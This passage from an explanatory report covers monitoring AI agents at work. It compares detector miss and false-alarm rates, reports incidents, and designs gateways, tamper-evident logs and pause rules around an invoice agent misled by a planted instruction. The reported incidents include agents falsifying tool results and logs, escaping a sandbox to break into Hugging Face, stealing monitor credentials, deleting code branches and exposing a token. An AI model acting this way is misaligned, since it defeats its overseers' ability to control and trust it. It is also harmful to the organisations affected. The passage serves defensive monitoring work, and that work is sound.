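Different detectors are likely to raise false alarms on the same harmless run when it is unusual in several ways. For example, an agent preparing the first annual report for a new auditor reads confidential figures, takes unfamiliar steps and writes to a new address. A data-flow check and a workflow check may both flag this legitimate task.

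Two detectors can also miss the same attacks. Language models that read the same trace may both be misled by the same planted text, and if an agent falsifies the log, every check that uses it is wrong. A better pair would use different records, such as network destinations and the finance program's own list of changes.

Combining detectors brought no gain in the test in *Pre-Crime for Agents*. At the same limit on false alarms, the best pair of detectors caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while one of its detectors alone caught 10. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with finding agents that employees use without permission, points out that detectors that respond to different evidence find more agents between them, while agreement between detectors makes a finding more certain. A company has to decide whether it wants to find more agents or be more certain of each finding, because one alarm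 rule can't maximise both.

Many working systems combine detectors in stages. A fast check runs on everything and a slower one runs only on what the first has flagged, so an alarm goes out only if both flag the same activity. Li and colleagues removed the fast check from Uber's detection system to measure its effect. Recall on their test set rose from 67% to about 80%, because the fast check had been discarding real attacks before they reached the slower one. False alarms rose from zero to two, and the cost per task went up by 29%.

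In auto mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, uses a similar two-stage design to approve its own actions. According to the blog gu-log (2026), the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while both stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, adding the second stage raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%.

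### From artificial traces to real work

Researchers use artificial traces because companies seldom publish logs of real attacks. Del Rosario had a language model write 43% of his training examples from templates, and he lists what such examples may lack:

- new methods of attack
- attackers who adapt to the detector
- legitimate work that looks odd
- the habits of a particular company

Templates can also add patterns that occur only in the attacks, such as a particular phrase. A detector that learns the phrase will do well in the test but fail in real use. The hospital runs used to test TraceAegis had a similar flaw, because normal and abnormal runs differed in length.

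Anthropic's figures show the same pattern. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the system missed 5.7% of harmful actions in 1,000 artificial tasks, about a third of the rate in the 52 real cases. The gap may be partly chance, since with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The two sets may also contain different kinds of action. Anthropic describes incidents inside the company in which the agent deleted branches of a code archive after misreading an instruction, or uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The agent was trying to help in these cases, so its actions don't look like theft.

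An outside test produced far worse results. It used tasks such as cleaning up branches and restarting services, and varied how precise the instruction was and how much damage a mistake could do. BestHub reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 harmful actions (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). Part of the difference arises because auto mode lets some actions through unchecked, such as edits to files in the project's own folder. But the classifier still missed 70% of the harmful actions it did check. BestHub is a secondary source and a language model did much of the labelling, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Still, miss rates for the same product range from 6% to 81%, which suggests that the choice of test affects the measured rate at least as much as the detector does.

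### What companies have reported from daily use

The field data from 2026 come mainly from companies that built the monitors themselves. Uber's data are the most informative about alarms. On Uber's own test set, the system had a precision of 100%. Analysts classed 34% of the alerts from employees' real runs as true and harmful, 17% as true but harmless in intent, and 49% as false. Many of the alerts classed as harmless in intent came from Uber's own security staff, who stage attacks as part of their job. Li and colleagues say most false alarms came from complicated runs, such as those analysing large codebases. They do not give the number of alerts, so outsiders cannot calculate the false positive rate.

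A precision of 34% is much better than the 2% in the calculation above, mainly because Uber was counting a more common kind of harm. Most of the harmful cases were credentials that employees or their agents had exposed by accident, and rare attacks hardly affect the figure. There were too many of these alerts for analysts to review by hand, and the credentials had often left the company by the time of review. Uber therefore added a simple filter that checks each prompt for typical password and key patterns before it reaches the agent. The filter flagged 212 credentials in hundreds of thousands of runs, and 206 of them were real (97%), so pattern matching can work better than a language model when the harm has a fixed form.

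OpenAI reports far fewer alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 triggered an alert of moderate severity, many of them in deliberate tests by staff, and none reached the highest level. That is less than one alert per 10,000 runs, few enough for people to read them all. The alert rate does not show how many harmful runs the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is reassuring but covers only cases that somebody noticed.

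Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. The comparison is with an average user who clicks through approval requests, which may be a low standard. It is still useful, because a detector that misses 17% of harmful actions can be an improvement if people miss more.

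Independent evidence is scarce. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (August 2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, so their survey does not cover Zavrak's study. They counted 47 papers on attacks and 12 on defences, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. Elsewhere they count 17 defence studies, which would make the ratio 2.8 to 1.

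A review by Hossain and colleagues found that monitoring agents while they run still lacks empirical validation, and that researchers have no standard procedure for comparing detectors. Most studies took place in laboratories, and few let attackers adjust their methods after seeing what the detector caught. The review lists detection methods for 13 types of vulnerability, some well studied and others barely explored. It found no dedicated method for detecting agents that escape from a sandbox, as OpenAI's did before they broke into Hugging Face.

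## Setting up the monitoring: the guidance of six cyber security agencies

Companies that already use agents can't wait for better tests of detectors. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies set out in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* what these companies should record and restrict, but left most of the settings to them. The invoice agent, which changed Northgate Paper's bank account because of a planted sentence, shows what a company still has to decide.

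### What the agencies ask for

| Recommendation | Consequence for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates, list it in a trusted registry, and refuse any agent or key that is not listed | It shares its account with no other agent or person |
| Monitor internal processes as well as inputs and outputs | The company records prompts, tool calls, use of memory, reasoning, decisions and actions |
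| Log the use of tools, with results in a form people can read | An accountant can follow what happened to the supplier register |
| Keep agents in isolated areas with no write access to logs | It can't edit the record of its own actions |
| Restrict permissions automatically when unexpected behaviour emerges | It loses the right to edit the register before anyone has read the alert |

A distinct identity would have helped OpenAI's investigators, who could not tell from a shared credential which agent had posted a message.

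The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Changing a supplier's bank details is not such a task, so the safest response is to remove that right and let the agent edit only addresses and contact names. The design below is for a company whose finance program can't grant one right without the other.

The agencies give no threshold for unusual behaviour, no learning period for a baseline, no retention period for logs and no response time. They want organisations to assign responsibility for errors, but do not suggest who should read the alerts. They give no rules for the privacy of the text in the logs. They ask for comprehensive logs of all agent operations and for storage-efficient methods that lose no critical information, but do not define what is critical.

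Some of this vagueness is justified, because the guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies of every kind, and a threshold that suits a bank would be wrong for a hospital. But the vagueness also means a company could follow most of the recommendations and still have alerts that nobody reads.

### One record for each event

The recorder should write one record for every tool call, including calls that it refuses. This is what the record of the register change might contain:

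| Field | Value in the faulty run |
|---|---|
| Run and position | Run 7731, tool call 3 |
| Time | 09:12:07 |
| Command | "Pay the Northgate Paper invoice that came in this morning" |
| Who gave it | The clerk's account |
| Agent | Its own identity, with the versions of its model, system prompt and tools |
| Action | Edit the supplier register |
| Arguments | Northgate Paper; account number; new value ends in 9027 |
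| Origin of the new value | Incoming email, untrusted |
| Results of the checks | Data flow: failed. Command: failed. Workflow: unusual |
| Decision | Refused |
| Reply from the register | None, because the call never reached it |
| Link to the previous record | A fingerprint of tool call 2 |

A login record would contain the time, the account and perhaps the action. Each of the other fields is needed for one of the checks. The command has to be attached to the call to check whether the clerk asked for a change of bank, and the agent's version is needed to select the right baseline.

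### Where the recorder sits

The best place for the recorder is a gateway, a program that every tool call passes through between the agent and the mailbox or the finance program. The gateway can record each call as the agent sent it and refuse any call that fails a check. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a commercial gateway, in public preview, that records tool calls with the caller's identity and a status such as completed, error or denied by policy.

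A gateway records only what passes through it. If the agent's server also stores a password for the finance program, the agent can bypass the gateway. The gateway should therefore keep the passwords, and the finance program should accept logins to the agent's account only from the gateway's address.

A gateway by itself does not give a complete trace, because the agent may plan, search documents or use local tools without it, as Wang (2026) concedes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway seller TrueFoundry. The agencies want records of these steps too, so the company needs a second recorder inside the agent's program. Its records are weaker evidence, since the agent may be able to influence that program. An analyst can use them to understand an alert but shouldn't dismiss an alert because of them.

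This arrangement suits the invoice agent, which can do harm only through a few business systems. It suits a programming agent less well, because a single local command can delete a folder without passing through a gateway.

### Comparing the gateway with the receiving systems

The finance program keeps its own list of changes. If the gateway attaches a number to each call and the finance program stores that number, a small separate program can compare the two lists every few minutes.

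| Gateway's record | Finance program's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A change | The same change | Normal |
| A change | Nothing | The call failed, or the reply to the agent was false |
| Nothing | A change under the agent's account | Somebody used the account without going through the gateway |
| A payment to 3310 | A payment to 9027 | Something altered the request on the way |

Only the top row needs no follow-up. This comparison partly addresses false tool calls like those in the OpenAI agents' transcripts, because the agent would have to deceive the finance program as well. It doesn't work for an outside website, whose owner has no reason to share its logs with the agent's operator.

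### Protecting the log

The gateway should write to the log through an account that can add records but not change or delete them. That stops the agent, but not an administrator with full access to the log's storage. A common safeguard is to chain the records with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data and that changes if the data change:

*h*ₙ = H(*record*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Each fingerprint *h* depends on the current record and the previous fingerprint. If somebody edits tool call 3, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The company copies the latest fingerprint every hour to a system that the log's administrators can't change, because otherwise a dishonest administrator could recompute the whole chain unnoticed.

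The chain shows whether a record was changed later, but not whether it was true when the gateway wrote it. An intruder who controls the gateway can write false records from then on, each with a valid fingerprint. The gateway therefore needs at least as much protection as the finance program. It is a realistic target, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool.

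### Where the three checks run

The order of the checks depends on which actions the company can still reverse.

| Moment | What the monitor does | Result in the faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk gives the command | Fills in the template of permitted effects and saves the account number, 3310 | Ready |
| Before each call that changes data | Checks the command template and the data labels | Refuses the register change |
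| After each call | Scores how unusual the step is | Raises an alert if the company counts changes of bank details as a separate step |
| Before the approval request reaches the manager | Compares the draft payment with the saved account | Holds the request if the draft says 9027 |
| At the end of the run | Compares the agent's report with the finance program's list | Finds the change missing from the report, if the change got through |

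The two checks that can block a call are simple comparisons in ordinary code, so they add little delay. The workflow check only raises alerts, because unusual activity can be legitimate, such as paying an invoice in Swiss francs.

After a refusal, the gateway can tell the agent that the change needs a separate command, and the agent can then draft the payment to the old account. Somebody should still look at the alert even though the run ends well, because the message with the planted sentence is still in the mailbox, where other agents may read it. Northgate Paper may also want to know that somebody is tampering with its invoices.

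### How long the baseline needs

The agencies recommend behavioural baselines as one way to detect unusual patterns. For an agent, the number of runs in the learning period matters more than the number of days. To have a 95% chance of recording a step that occurs in a share *p* of all runs, a company needs about

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p* runs.

| How often the step occurs | Runs needed | Working days at 40 invoices a day |
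|---|---|---|
| In 1 run out of 10 | 29 | 1 |
| In 1 run out of 100 | 299 | 8 |
| In 1 run out of 1,000 | 2,995 | 75 |

After two weeks, the monitor will recognise the common steps but still raise alerts for many harmless rare ones. A longer learning period helps only if the runs in it are clean and the agent stays the same. If the model or system prompt changes every few months, a 75-day learning period would leave little time to use the result. Yearly events, such as the annual accounts, will always look new.

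It's better to start with the template, the labels and a few fixed rules, which don't have to be learned. Until the baseline has settled, it's better to treat the workflow alerts as advisory. This fits the agencies' advice to deploy agents in phases and widen their access gradually. The invoice agent could spend its first weeks reading invoices and drafting payments, with no write access to the register. Its runs from that period would also be safer to use as examples for the baseline.

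### Testing with planted faults

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend penetration tests and attack exercises aimed specifically at agents' behaviour. They also want regular assessments of whether agents can get past monitors, filters and human approval. For the invoice agent, a company can copy the finance program, fill it with invented suppliers and plant faults:

- an invoice with a hidden instruction to change the account
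- two suppliers with similar names
- a rejected draft that the agent could fix by editing the register
- a clerk who asks for a friend's account number
- a change made under the agent's account without the gateway
- a recorder that stops working in the middle of a run

The last two test the monitoring system itself. A monitor that receives no records raises no alerts, so it can look the same as one watching a well-behaved agent. The gateway should refuse all calls that change data if it can't write to the log.

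A few successful tests prove little, because a monitor that catches 30 faults out of 30 could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%, by the same calculation that gave the learning period. The tests should also measure how long it takes for a fault to trigger an alert, for a person to open the alert, and then for a decision to be made. The on-call staff should not know when a test is coming, and some tests should take place at weekends, when the worst of the attack on Hugging Face happened. Afterwards, the company has to remove the test runs from the baseline data.

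### Who may pause a run

OpenAI's on-call staff understood much of what was happening in June 2026 and advised letting the test continue. A response plan should therefore specify in advance which events stop a run, whatever the person on duty thinks of them. The agencies call for protocols that automatically reduce permissions when triggered. In a statement on the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also calls for means to interrupt or halt an agent where necessary.

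The guidance gives no times, so the ones in this ladder are suggestions for a company with a modest number of payments.

| Event | Automatic response | Person in charge | Deadline for that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual step, with no failed check | Alert | Accounts supervisor | Before the manager approves the payment |
| One refused call | The run continues without the change | Accounts supervisor | The same working day |
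| The agent tries another way to make a refused change | The run pauses, and the agent can only read | Security analyst on duty | 15 minutes |
| The two lists of changes disagree, or records are missing | All runs of this agent pause, and the gateway blocks its account | Security analyst on duty | 15 minutes, day or night |
| The agent has affected another organisation | As above | Head of security | Contact that organisation within 24 hours |

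Anyone named in the table may pause a run without asking a superior. Restarting one should require two people, one from accounts and one from security. Pausing is made easier than restarting because an invoice delayed until the afternoon does little harm, whereas a payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

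An agent that controls a production line or answers emergency calls would need different escalation steps, because stopping it can itself be dangerous. For such agents, the agencies recommend "graceful degradation", which means that the agent keeps some functions when others fail. An attacker could deliberately trigger a pause, but that risk is acceptable for invoices because clerks can pay them by hand for a day.

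A pause can also leave work half finished. If the agent has changed the register but not yet drafted the payment, somebody has to restore the old account number, so the record of every successful change should include the old value.

### A common format that is not finished

A company that uses agents from several suppliers would want them all to produce records in the same format. The OpenTelemetry project has been developing one. Its records consist of spans, each describing one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for such things as the agent's identifier, its version, the model it uses and the operation "execute tool". The company would have to add its own fields for data labels, check results and permitted effects.

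The format can still change. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop at their own pace. According to Wang, the repository was still marked "Development" on 21 August and had no official release. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now contains only a notice of the move.

Existing recording software also keeps to the older names by default and switches to the newer ones only if the user sets an option. Two versions are therefore in use at the same time, along with names that various companies invented before the standard existed. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, compared more than a dozen recording tools in May. Groves is an engineer at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and calls his ranking personal. Some of the faults he found would matter to a behavioural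 monitor:

- Two tools replaced the standard names with their own.
- One tool sent every value as text, including numbers.
- One tool attached tool calls to the operation above them and gave them no spans of their own.

A monitor that checks the order of steps may be unable to reconstruct that order from records of the last kind. The failure can also go unnoticed because, as Groves points out, mismatched names produce zeros on a dashboard rather than an error message. A rule that looks for tool calls under the wrong name would likewise find none and raise no alarm. Groves advises inspecting the raw records, and planting faults can also reveal the problem.

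Suppliers are adopting the standard anyway. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that lets customers export traces of Claude-based agents to their own monitoring tools in OpenTelemetry's format. Software without such an export still needs manual work. In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described this work as substantial for each new agent framework. OpenTelemetry is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

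A sensible company would use the standard names where they exist, note which version it uses, and retest its rules after every update. Waiting for a final version would leave it without records in the meantime.

### How much there is to store

Suppose all the agents in a large company complete 10,000 runs a day, each with 40 events, and a record takes 5 kilobytes:

10,000 × 40 × 5 kB = 2 GB a day, or about 730 GB a year

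An ordinary disk can hold that. The invoice agent's share, at 40 runs a day, would be 8 megabytes.

The volume grows sharply if the company stores everything the language model reads. A model usually receives the history of the run again at every step, so the text gets longer as the run goes on. If each event adds its 5 kilobytes to that text and the recorder saves the whole text every time, one run takes

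5 kB × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,100 kB

instead of 200 kilobytes. The daily total rises from 2 to 41 gigabytes, and the yearly total to about 15 terabytes. Most of it consists of copies. The agencies warn that agents' logs are often repetitive and that their bulk makes it harder to find what matters. The simplest remedy is to store each piece of text once and refer to it by its fingerprint in later records, which brings the total back to near 2 gigabytes.

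Some companies save money by not keeping every record. Snowflake warns that this leaves gaps when investigators need the data most, though the warning appears in its announcement of a product for storing such data cheaply. Srikumar and Nguyen see sampling as a useful lesson from network monitoring, where a device may log one packet in 1,000. That is enough to recognise a flood of traffic, but the same rate would be useless for the invoice agent because it would miss a single faulty run 99.9% of the time.

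Their other suggestion, to monitor high-stakes agents more closely, suits payments much better. A list of tool calls may be enough for an agent that summarises meeting notes, but the invoice agent needs a full record of every call that changes data.

Analysing the records can cost more than keeping them. Srikumar and Nguyen cite classifiers that Anthropic uses to check its models' output for policy violations. The classifiers originally added about 23% to computing costs. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by checking all output with a light method and using the expensive method only on suspicious output. These figures are for text that models write, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of checking tool calls.

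### Who reads the alerts

The earlier example of 10,000 runs produces 100 false alarms a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take almost 17 hours, more than two full-time jobs. At the same false positive rate of 1%, the invoice agent alone would cause two false alarms in a five-day week. A small team could therefore monitor one narrow agent, but not hundreds of agents with the same detector.

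Ten minutes may also be too short if the wrong person gets the alert. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank whose agents check new clients, a reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, and a security analyst may not have the expertise. Similarly, an accounts supervisor can recognise a plausible change of bank faster than someone in the security department, but may not know what a missing log record means, so the response ladder divides the alerts between them.

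The agencies ask organisations to define who owns the risk, which is harder than it looks. In the example, the accounts department uses the agent, the IT department runs the gateway, the security department reads the SIEM system, and outside companies supply the language model and the finance program. Each may have part of the evidence and can reasonably expect somebody else to be watching. The accounts department is the natural owner because it benefits from the agent and can do without it for a day. It should name one person to receive the results of the planted faults and decide whether the agent keeps its permissions.

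### The people whose text is in the log

The invoice agent's log contains the clerk's commands, suppliers' letters and the bank details of self-employed people. If the company follows the advice to record prompts and reasoning, it also builds a detailed record of how each clerk works. According to the guidance, the sensitive information collected in an agent system makes the system an attractive target. A log containing copies of that information gives attackers another place to steal it from.

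OpenTelemetry records the full content of prompts, tool calls and results only if the user opts in, according to the project's *Inside the LLM Call*. Leaving this content out protects privacy but considerably weakens detection, as Zavrak's tests showed.

The company can avoid much of this conflict by separating checking from storing. The gateway reads the full content of each call while it runs the checks, and then keeps only what an investigator is likely to need:

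| Material | Who may read it | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, time, agent, results of checks | Security and accounts | One year |
| Arguments of calls that changed data | Security and accounts | One year |
| Full text of messages and reasoning | Security, after an alert, with a note of the reason | 30 days, or until an investigation ends |

These periods are suggestions too. Thirty days is shorter than the up to 54 days OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done in the Medicare incident. A company that plans to search old runs for newly discovered kinds of misbehaviour will want to keep more text for longer, and it should be able to justify that to the people who wrote the text. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to use only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary.

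The company can delete a letter without breaking the hash chain if the chain contains only the letter's fingerprint and the letter is stored separately. The clerks should know what the log records, and the company should rule out using it to measure how fast they work. Otherwise the clerks have a reason to avoid the agent or to give it commands that reveal as little as possible, which would make the command check less accurate.

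Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a shared format should include privacy protections from the start, covering what companies log, how long they keep it and who has access to it. Wang points out that OpenTelemetry defines the structure of the data but leaves these decisions to the operator.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. For most kinds of system, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain.

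These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before then an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

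An agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside both groups, so the Act would not require the company to keep the agent's logs. An agent that decides whether a person gets a loan would fall into one of them, and the 30-day limit in the table above might be too short for some of its records.

### Extend the old tools, buy new ones or block first?

The agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are software running on ordinary machines and networks, so they face many of the same threats, and that principles such as least privilege and incident response are already proven. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate repeated that measures specific to AI should "complement, not replace" established practice. The agencies have no product to sell,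 but they have reason to lean towards caution, because they are responsible for protecting governments and infrastructure, and others bear the loss when a restricted agent leaves work undone.

Exabeam and other sellers of monitoring software emphasise what the old tools miss. Snowflake, for example, writes that traditional request logs are no longer enough for agents that work over many steps. These companies have a commercial interest in saying so, but the faulty invoice run supports their claim. That doesn't mean a company needs a new category of product. In Zavrak's tests, fairly old classification methods did well once they received the content of the tool calls, which suggests that the problem lies more in what is recorded than in how it is analysed.

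These two positions differ less than they seem to, because the agencies are discussing management and the sellers are discussing tools. The agencies acknowledge that the tools for securing agents have gaps and that rules designed for people don't always apply to agents. A company can add a gateway and new checks and still send the alerts to its existing SIEM system, where the same analysts handle them under the same incident plan.

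Others would put blocking before detection. Microsoft researchers took this approach in FIDES, as did Google DeepMind researchers in CaMeL. Replit gave its agent a separate database after the deletion. Refusing a call takes no analyst time and happens before the call can do harm. Microsoft and Google also sell agents, so they benefit from a method that would let customers trust an agent without a team to watch it. But blocking stops agents from finishing some of their work, and this loss was high in tests of both systems.

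Srikumar and Nguyen, who want monitoring as well as limits on agents, argue that no mature monitoring infrastructure yet exists at the scale on which companies use agents. The costs are high, the records are scattered among companies that don't share them, and there is no common format. Meanwhile, by their figures, the share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or carry out transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Their article doesn't promote a product, and a shared format would help buyers more than established sellers, who gain when switching is difficult.

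The large AI companies are a partial counterexample to Srikumar and Nguyen's claim, since OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its coding agents. But OpenAI and Uber had to build their own systems, which few companies can afford, and Anthropic's trace export was still in beta in October. The claim probably still holds for hundreds of different agents.

Companies have the strongest reason to block actions when they can name a few that could cause most of the harm, as with the invoice agent. A rule that it may not change bank details would take an afternoon to write and would prevent the fraud in the example even if nobody read the log. Owners of research or programming agents can't make such a short list, so they depend more on records and on people with time to read them.
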